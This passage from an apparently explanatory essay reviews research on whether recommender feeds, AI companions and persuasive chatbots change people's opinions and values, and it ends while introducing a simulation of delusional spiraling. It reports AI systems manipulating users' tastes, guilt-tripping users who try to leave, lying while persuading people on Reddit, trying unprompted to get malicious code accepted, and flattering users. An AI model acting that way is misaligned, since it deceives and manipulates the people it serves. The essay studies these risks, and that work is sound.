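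An earlier study, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), simulated users who gradually adopted tastes they expected the system to satisfy, much as people might learn to like action films if their town's only cinema showed little else. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. The researchers scored each recommender by the users' tastes at the time, by their starting tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

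| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Starting tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by almost a third, but the users' original selves would have found the recommendations worthless. The penalty fixed most of this with a modest drop in engagement, but it also discourages changes that people would welcome, such as a growing love of classical music. Because the researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulating users, it can't show how often real recommenders do it.

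*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines this kind of manipulation precisely. A system exploits user tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training wouldn't have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' tastes. This definition doesn't require an intention to manipulate, or even an explicit model of the user's opinions.

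In their simulation, a system made each user 30 recommendations from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. Seeing the opposing side's articles made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's. The system first tested what left-wing users liked, then showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. Finally, it switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the same to right-wing users with the sides swapped. It didn't use this strategy on centrists, since it couldn't make them more likely to click.

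Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into the simulation, so this isn't evidence that real users respond the same way. A simple baseline that tried sources at random and then stuck with the most successful one earned similar rewards. Training therefore led the system to manipulate the simulated users even though it had little need to.

### Experiments on real feeds

Real feeds show people things they wouldn't choose on reflection. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking selected for each of 806 recruited users with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility toward political opponents. Users also felt worse about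 the other side after reading them.

Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users whether they wanted to see more tweets like the ones they were shown. Overall, the ranked tweets scored slightly higher than the latest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but the ranked political tweets scored 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own tests had found that the ranking kept people on the site longer, so at least for politics, a ranking that held users' attention showed them tweets they said they wanted less than the latest ones.

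Following people's stated wishes wouldn't remove all the hostility, however. When the researchers re-sorted the tweets by those wishes, anger fell, but hostility toward the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Most of the improvement came from removing attacks on the reader's own side.

These results concern reactions to individual tweets, which may fade quickly. To look for lasting effects, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 US election, studying 23,377 users for three months. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), they report cutting the share of posts from politically like-minded sources to 36.2% for some users, compared with 53.7% for the others. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the study could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

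Another experiment in the project moved Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for a few months. According to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from a research institute at George Washington University, these users spent much less time on the platforms. Their political attitudes didn't detectably change either. The algorithm was good at capturing attention, but removing it didn't detectably undo any political effect it might have had.

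Later researchers had more success when they targeted hostile posts directly. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X (formerly Twitter). A language model identified posts that expressed contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices. A week with fewer such posts made people feel 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, and a week with more made people feel 2.48 degrees colder. Both results were barely statistically significant, and the posts' effects on anger and sadness had faded by the end of the study.

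About 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, which fits Dai's worry that people can't reliably tell when they are being influenced. But if an unnoticed change moves someone two degrees, failing to notice it may not matter much unless the effects accumulate.

The longest of these experiments gives little sign that they do. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months, including rankings that promoted posts showing compassion or curiosity, or added reliable news. Together, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees, and lowered an overall index of political hostility by 0.03 standard deviations. Well-being and empathy for opponents didn't change. The rankings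 were applied by a browser extension that worked only on desktop computers, so changing the whole platform might do more.

A study of X suggests that turning a feed algorithm off can be a misleading test of its influence on users' views. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among the roughly 1,200 who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans emphasize, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favorably. Among people who already used the algorithm, turning it off changed none of these views.

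The algorithm had led some people to follow conservative activists, and users kept following such accounts after it was turned off. A chronological feed could therefore keep showing posts from accounts the algorithm had introduced. This may help explain the null results at Meta, although the platforms differ. It is also a clear example of something between briefly catching someone's attention and changing their values, because one click on "follow" can affect what a person reads for years.

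Opinions did shift, but neither party loyalty nor hostility toward the other party changed significantly. Different news can lead someone to distrust a foreign leader without making them care less about honesty or other people's lives. These experiments therefore show that feeds can change particular opinions, but give little evidence that feeds change the deeper commitments behind those opinions. The experiments also lasted months at most, and couldn't compare people who grew up with such feeds to otherwise similar people who didn't.

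### AI companions

A recommender mostly chooses among things people have already made. A system that generates its own conversation can adjust every sentence to one person, so it can produce stimuli further from anything that person has encountered. AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as friends or partners, are an early example. They are available at any hour, and *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) notes that users don't have to worry about annoying them. If people judge friendship partly by how attentive and patient someone is, a companion could exaggerate both qualities.

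Talking to an AI companion can relieve loneliness in the short term about as much as talking to another person, according to a study cited in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025). But *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained use predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. The risk seems greatest for heavy, emotionally dependent users who already lack human support, according to *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026). However, people whose friendships are failing may turn to companions for that reason, so these patterns don't show whether the companion use or the loss of human contact came first.

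Randomized trials can help with this problem. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with an AI companion or playing word games. On average, the companion had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. But ten minutes a day is not much, and the participants hadn't sought out a companion.

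A larger trial by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's style and the type of conversation, not the amount of use, so this result can't show that heavy use caused the loneliness.

Some companies make it harder for people to stop using their apps. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, in which five of six companion apps responded to goodbyes with emotional pressure, such as making users feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. The messages kept people talking, but the researchers found that they stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, which resembles the effect of a near-miss on a slot machine.

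Trials that measure loneliness and dependence can't show whether AI companions change what people value in a friend. Someone who chats with a companion every night may just have a habit. If he comes to think that a good friend never disagrees or needs anything, and drops the friends who do, his values have changed. His satisfaction wouldn't show that the change was harmless, since users sometimes rate even troubling chatbot conversations highly.

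### People adapt, set rules and leave

People have defenses that gull chicks lack. They get bored, recognize tricks they have seen before, and delete apps that waste their time. In the X experiment, 24% of users were using the chronological feed at the start, although the algorithmic one was the default.

People also limit themselves when they have the tools. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022) ran an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Those who could set binding limits on their own screen time cut their use of social media and similar apps by about 16%. Others who were paid to cut back for a few weeks kept using the apps less after the payments ended, which suggests that much of their earlier use was habit. The economists estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use. Although that is a serious loss of time, people who choose to limit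 an app still know that they want something else.

The possibility of leaving can also restrain the system. In the nurse's example, reshaping tastes earns 4 units in the first ten sessions and 81 in the next ninety. If a share $q$ of users like her quit after the first ten, the average falls to

$$4 + 81(1-q)$$

This is less than the 60 units from gardening videos when $q$ is above about 31%. A system that learns from enough departures would therefore stop trying to reshape tastes. If only 10% of users left, it would still gain by continuing, and the remaining users would be those whose tastes had changed.

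Quitting a social media platform is harder when everyone else stays on it. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found that college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks if other students kept using it, but would have paid an average of $28 to have everyone at their college give it up. Many apparently would have preferred a world without TikTok but used it because their friends did. A shared rule might solve that problem where one student's self-control can't.

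These defenses work best against captured attention and unwanted habits, because the person still has a reason to resist. The nurse can delete the app if she regrets the hours she spends on political quarrels. But if she has come to believe that following every quarrel is her civic duty, she may make it a rule never to miss one.

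## How far AI can argue people into new views

Someone might also argue the nurse into thinking that it is her duty to follow every quarrel. Rohin Shah's answer to Dai relied on explicit reasoning to catch mistaken intuitions. If an AI can build a convincing case for either side of a question, people may be as easy to mislead through reasoning as through intuition.

Much of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) draws on two years of studies with more than 80,000 participants. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure political opinions, which can change without a change in values. Suppose a man talks to a chatbot about the minimum wage. If he now supports raising it, his attitude to a policy has changed. If he now thinks his own employer is wrong to pay so little,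 he has changed a moral judgment. His values have changed only if he comes to care about something he didn't care about before, such as the welfare of strangers, and judges other questions by it too. All of these could change without him taking any political action, such as signing a petition.

### What a ten-point shift means

In a typical experiment, people rate how much they agree with a statement from 0 to 100, talk with an AI that has instructions to argue for one side, and then rate the statement again. Other people have a conversation that doesn't try to persuade them. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, usually with an adjustment for where people started:

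$$\text{effect} = \bar{y}_{\text{persuaded}} - \bar{y}_{\text{control}}$$

The control group is necessary because people seldom give exactly the same number twice. An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone changed their view a little, or that a few people switched sides and the rest didn't change.

In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, conversations with the model GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months, according to Linch's *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026). Another team had AI systems argue for leading candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. These conversations changed voters' preferences more than traditional video ads do, according to Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). But a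 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies found that AI was on average about as persuasive as people. Results varied widely with the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

Conversation seems to be an important part of what makes AI persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study led by Kobi Hackenburg, tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Talking with an AI moved opinions 41% to 52% more than reading one message by the same model, and 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions by as much as 27%. Using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the individual made less difference. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

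### AI against champion debaters

Few of these experiments compared AI with highly persuasive people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared it with some of the best human persuaders they could find. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations, and the researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

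The policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes and covered ten British proposals. A group of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, had picked the proposals they expected to argue for most persuasively. They had about eight hours of paid research time and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives each group's effect compared with a neutral chat, and how much further the AI moved people than that group did.

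| Human persuaders | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Even the most persuasive human, one of the coached debaters, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four points below the AI's. Among people who had opposed a proposal beforehand, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of humans.

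During their coaching, the debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's views, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which wasn't statistically significant.

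The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers limited its replies to roughly human speed and length, a restriction that might also serve as a safeguard. Without that limit, the AI replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54.

A fourth experiment measured behavior. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Linch objects that people may decide differently when more than a fraction of a pound is at stake.

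Changing what people do may also take different methods from changing what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behavior. But Hackenburg and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that study, note that an AI's effects on attitudes and on actions can be uncorrelated, and that conversations full of information are less effective at getting people to act.

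Most of the change in attitudes wore off. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 rated the policies again. In this group the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared when the researchers offered people a new bonus about four and a half months later. The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up, but a difference that lasts for months is hard to explain as politeness toward the experimenters.

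A lasting shift of 1.9 points is small for one conversation, but many people talk to an AI every day. If ten conversations each caused a lasting shift of 1.9 points and the shifts added up, they would move someone 19 points. They might not add up, because a person hearing the same case for the tenth time has probably already been persuaded by it as much as she will be. Hackenburg and colleagues say this still needs testing.

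### More claims, true or false

The handicap experiment suggests that AI out-persuades people by making more factual claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without restrictions and about 12 with them. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across the groups of human and AI persuaders. Warmth seems to have mattered less. The restrictions lowered people's ratings of the AI's arguments, and of how much they had learned from it, by about 12 points, but lowered their sense that it understood them by only 7. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

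Changing someone's mind with facts is usually good, but the number of *accurate* claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, accounting for 75% of the variation. People also barely noticed inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of just 0.05 with the other person's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell why more claims persuade more people. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that appeals to a particular listener. People may also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. That would resemble the gull chick's mistake, since the listener would be responding to a feature that often accompanies a good case but that an AI can easily exaggerate.

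Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether AI is more persuasive when it argues for the truth. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it and was allowed to lie. The AI substantially raised belief when it argued for the conspiracy and substantially lowered it when it argued against, and neither the true nor the false side was consistently more persuasive. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and trusted AI more afterward.

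A belief formed in such a conversation does badly on the test of whether the opposite influence would have worked just as well. Some results were more encouraging. Large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued against a conspiracy than when it argued for one, and later corrections undid the effect of arguing for one. Telling the AI to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. The value of such a conversation as evidence therefore depends largely on the AI's training and instructions, which the listener usually can't see.

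Persuasion can affect private choices too. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending* (2026) describes a study of 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India in which Gemini 3 Pro influenced beliefs and spending decisions, particularly about finance. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 233 people that covered purchases and emotional decisions, such as how to resolve a conflict. These choices are closer to daily life than opinions on British policy, but a person can be persuaded to buy the wrong thing without changing what they want from life.

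### Five minutes on right and wrong

One experiment deals more directly with values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). In one act, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class, and in another, a manager promotes a relative who is bad at her job. After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four acts, the chatbot tried to shift the rating by discussing the act. For the other four, it talked about something neutral, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

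If someone's first rating was above 5, the chatbot steered them toward leniency by bringing up things like the pressure the person was under. If it was below 5, the chatbot steered them toward strictness by bringing up things like harm they might have foreseen. These were the average ratings of people who also answered two weeks later:

| | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
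| Chatbot steered toward strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot steered toward leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

So ratings moved in both directions, and the changes were still there after two weeks. But the chatbot always pushed toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way by themselves. Someone who gives an act a 9 may have been in a severe mood, and will probably give it a lower number next time whoever she talks to in between. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. If the average rating is $m$ and the correlation between first and second ratings is $r$, then people who first gave a rating of $x$ will on average give

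$$m + r(x - m)$$

the second time. Suppose $m$ is 5.5 and $r$ is 0.75. A first rating of 7.5 then becomes 7.0, which would account for the whole immediate shift toward leniency. A rating of 3.2 becomes about 3.8, or a little under half of the shift toward strictness.

Teng and colleagues reply by splitting the acts from the neutral chats in the same way, into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below it. Neither group's ratings changed significantly over the five minutes, while ratings of the acts the chatbot had discussed did. This is a good answer for the immediate effect, but the two-week result is less clear, because by then ratings of the high-rated acts from the neutral chats had also fallen significantly. Ratings of the discussed acts stayed where they were, which the researchers take as a sign that the persuasion lasted. But if those ratings would have fallen anyway, the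 chatbot's lasting contribution to leniency is smaller than it looks in the table. For strictness, the comparison over those two weeks wasn't statistically significant.

A stronger design would choose the direction at random, so that the chatbot sometimes had to push a rating of 7 toward 9. Comparison with the neutral chats also doesn't show whether the chatbot's steering changed people's minds or whether five minutes of thinking about the act would have had the same effect. The chatbot was instructed to ask people for their reasons and offer considerations they had missed. Someone who has that kind of conversation with a friend may well end up with a more moderate view, and we wouldn't normally call that change corruption.

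The researchers also conclude that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them, because participants found the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing. A more direct test would have been to ask participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do.

The changes were too limited to be called changes in moral values. The researchers deliberately chose acts that people find moderately wrong, which left room for opinions to change. Someone who comes to judge the teacher with the ruler less harshly may have thought about how hard it is to control a class, and still care as much about children as before. Ratings of how much punishment each person deserved shifted only weakly and inconsistently in the direction the chatbot argued for, which suggests that it had little effect on other judgments even about the same case.

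### Why elections haven't shown it

In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of it in that year's American midterm elections and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it by Republicans, but polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is a crude test, because many things affect an election and ads don't show how persuasive AI is in conversation.

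Text messages are a better comparison. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns using AI to text with more voters than before and sometimes to persuade them. One campaign got a response from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted, according to Tadepalli. Even if every one of those voters moved as far as people did in Hackenburg's experiments, the average shift among everyone the campaign targeted would be

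$$0.017 \times 12.9 \approx 0.2 \text{ points}$$

and only about 0.03 points some months later. An AI can be better than any debater and still have almost no effect on an election if hardly anyone replies.

Covert propaganda hasn't visibly done better. OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread. But the operations that get caught may be the clumsy ones. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) grants that AI can make foreign campaigns larger and better, but leaves open whether they change public opinion.

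Simon thinks AI persuasion is limited because it is hard to get people's attention and harder still to change a view they already hold. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful for a campaign but not revolutionary. Tadepalli adds that volunteers in experiments treat the AI as trustworthy by default, and that people willing to discuss a policy with a stranger may not hold strong views about it.

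The best test so far is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026). Some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people to sit through an argument.

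This is less reassuring about values. An economic policy may seldom come up when someone wants a recipe or help with a spreadsheet, so the quiet chatbot may have had few chances to argue. But people also ask chatbots about their marriages, their careers and what they owe their parents, and when they do, they are already listening. The retired teacher brought up her duty to her family herself, so her assistant didn't have to compete for her attention.

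Some of the most harmful kinds of persuasion need to work on only one person, so elections may also be the wrong place to look for harm. AISI cites reports of state-linked workers using AI to build false identities and get jobs at Western companies, and of extremist groups using it to recruit. In one of AISI's own tests in 2026, an AI model tried to persuade the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code, although nobody had told it to.

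### Whether persuasion can go far beyond the human range

Superhuman persuasion in the full sense means being clearly better than the best humans across many real settings, so beating debaters in a text chat about British policy doesn't qualify. Linch also counts building relationships, leading movements and deceiving people as persuasion. By that broad standard, Linch placed AI in autumn 2026 somewhere between an average person and an average professional, partly because its successes in experiments had so few visible effects in the wider world.

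Experiments may also understate what AI can do, because researchers have to behave ethically. Linch describes a study in which researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts were more persuasive than about 98% of the forum's users. They also lied, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counselor. A real manipulator would have no reason to avoid such lies, though most audiences are less willing to listen than people who have asked for counterarguments.

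One reason to expect AI to become more persuasive is that it can practice far more than any human. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* points out that many strategies work only after long refinement on a particular kind of person. A salesman might meet a few thousand customers in his career, whereas an AI could learn from millions of conversations. It could also combine talents that one person rarely has, using a preacher's approach with one listener and a scientist's with another. The weak results for personalization so far suggest that current models aren't good at matching their approach to the listener.

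Friendship could also make an AI more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues note that all their persuaders were strangers, and that messages from people we know can be unusually effective. Gausen (2025) reports in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* that people in AISI's longer studies sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less, and became most attached to systems that made only moderate efforts to build a relationship. An AI might need far fewer than 37 claims to persuade someone who has confided in it for years.

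*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* considers a powerful AI that could influence a person's allies and social media feed as well as the person directly. It argues that the truth probably would not win out, because people rarely resist what everyone they trust believes. Having another AI argue the opposite side would help only to the extent that debate between AIs helps people find the truth, and how much it does is still uncertain.

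There are also reasons to expect a limit to how persuasive AI can become. When its replies matched the coached debaters' in length and speed, AI was no more persuasive than they were, so its lead in those experiments came from writing more and faster. It already replies almost instantly, and people can read only so much, so it has little left to gain from writing faster or at greater length.

Training is another obstacle, because an AI learning to persuade needs to practice on real people, who are slow and expensive. A chess program can play itself millions of times and get the result of each game immediately, but an AI that practices persuasion on other AIs may learn tricks that work only on them. Hackenburg's follow-up suggests that training on opinion changes measured right after a conversation would mostly reward changes that fade. Learning to change what someone cares about ten years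 from now would be much harder, because each attempt would take ten years to score.

People may also grow wary of persuasive AI as they encounter more of it, much as they learned to distrust spam. There is little sign of this so far, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labeling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive.

Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, still thinks AI is reasonably likely to surpass the best humans at persuasion in the near future, though perhaps not before it can fully automate AI research. Linch also argues that AI could do great harm even if it only matches the best humans, for example by entrenching preferences that people wouldn't have reached through better reflection. The cult recruit's leaders needed several people and a whole weekend to change one student. An AI with the same skill could give that much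 attention to millions of people at once.

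## How a well-meaning AI could mislead human reflection

An AI can change someone's values without anybody wanting it to. When the retired teacher wonders whether she owes her family so much of her time, her assistant might draft many arguments, predict how she would react to each, and show her the ones it predicts would convince her most. It may do this in good faith, treating her agreement as a sign that it has understood what she cares about. But an argument might convince her because it is sound or because it flatters her and suits her mood, and the assistant would select it in either case.

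### Picking the best of a thousand arguments

Suppose an argument's convincingness $C$ is the sum of its validity $V$, meaning how good it really is, and its mere appeal $A$:

$$C = V + A$$

Suppose an argument's validity $V$ and appeal $A$ are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 1,000 draws from this distribution averages about 3.24. Convincingness, $V + A$, has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the most convincing of 1,000 arguments scores about $3.24 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 4.6$ on average. Validity and appeal contribute equally to the spread, so on average half of that score, 2.3, is validity. An assistant that could measure validity directly would find an argument with a validity of about 3.24. Selecting for convincingness is less effective, but the teacher still gets one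 sounder than about 99% of all arguments.

This depends on the bell curve, which makes extreme values very rare. Suppose instead that an argument's appeal exceeds any number $a$ above 1 with probability $1/a^2$. One argument in a hundred then has an appeal above 10, and one in ten thousand has an appeal above 100. Statisticians say that such a distribution has a *heavy tail*. If validity still follows the bell curve, the average validity of the most convincing argument changes like this:

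| Arguments drafted | Appeal follows the bell curve | Appeal has a heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | less than 0.01 |

With a heavy tail, selecting from a few arguments helps, but selecting from very many undoes the benefit. The most appealing of 1,000 arguments typically has an appeal of about 38, and its validity is barely above average. Although it is no less valid than an argument picked at random, a mediocre argument may do more harm if the teacher can't resist it than if she dismisses it.

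Much also depends on how well she detects errors. In the bell-curve case, if she sees through enough tricks to halve the spread of appeal, the winning argument's validity rises from 2.3 to 2.9. In the heavy-tailed case, halving every argument's appeal raises the winner's validity only from about 0.1 to 0.2, because the arguments with the most extreme appeal still win. She would need to catch those few, which are the ones she finds hardest to doubt.

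### Goodhart's law

This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen. In the simplest, called "regressional", the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so whatever scores highest has probably been lucky and is worse than its score. The bell-curve example is regressional, and selection still improves the argument there.

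*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) later found that the law's strength depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. When the gap follows a bell curve, only a very weak version of the law holds. When the distribution has heavier tails, meaning extreme gaps are more common, a higher score can even indicate a worse result.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, applied this to the training of chatbots. Developers usually penalize a chatbot for straying too far from its original behavior, hoping to limit the damage from mistakes in the reward. Kwa and colleagues proved that loosening the penalty can make the chatbot more and more useful if those mistakes have light tails, but that if they have heavy tails, a chatbot can earn unlimited reward while being no more useful than when it started. The reward models they tested,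 which score a chatbot's answers during training, seemed to have light tails. That is mildly reassuring, but nobody has made the same measurement on people listening to moral arguments.

Validity and appeal may not be independent either. A careful argument about family duty has to include exceptions, which make it less stirring than a careless one that contains only what the teacher would like to hear. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and finds that the basic result still holds when goal and error both have light tails. But in one example, where the error is heavy-tailed and large errors tend to occur with low values of the goal, pushing the measure higher lowers the value of the goal. If the most appealing moral arguments are less valid than average, a long search for appealing arguments could leave the teacher worse off than no search.

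### Chatbots that agree too much

Training today's chatbots on human preferences is similar to drafting a thousand arguments for each user and selecting among them, though chatbots don't usually do that. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so this training encourages *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with users or flattering them.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people giving advice did. The researchers also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all 2,000 cases, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them on average.

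In one of three experiments, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either validated their actions or disapproved of them. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the validating chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Some participants described sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "fair". In another experiment, telling people the advice came from an AI rather than a person made them trust it less but didn't significantly weaken its effect.

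The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been at fault, and a person who refuses to apologize after the chatbot validated them may be right. The results also concern people's judgments about a single quarrel, and those judgments can change while their values stay the same. But if a chatbot excused someone in every quarrel for years, she might stop thinking that apologies matter much.

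A smaller study found less effect on opinions. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day workweek with one of four versions of the same chatbot. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement, one to be more sycophantic, and one to be less sycophantic, while the fourth had no added instructions. On a test of factual questions in which simulated users kept pressing for a different answer, the accurate version got 81.9% right, the ordinary one 59.6% and the most sycophantic one 8.7%. Yet participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others.

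How often people changed their opinions didn't differ significantly between versions of the chatbot, but with about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Encouragingly, people didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. If users stop rewarding flattery beyond a certain point, pressure from ratings may not keep making chatbots more sycophantic.

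### Misleading someone with true facts

Long conversations with a chatbot have left some people certain of outlandish beliefs, such as that they have made a great mathematical discovery. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases. An obvious remedy is to make chatbots tell the truth. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to try to explain these cases and to test whether that remedy would be enough.

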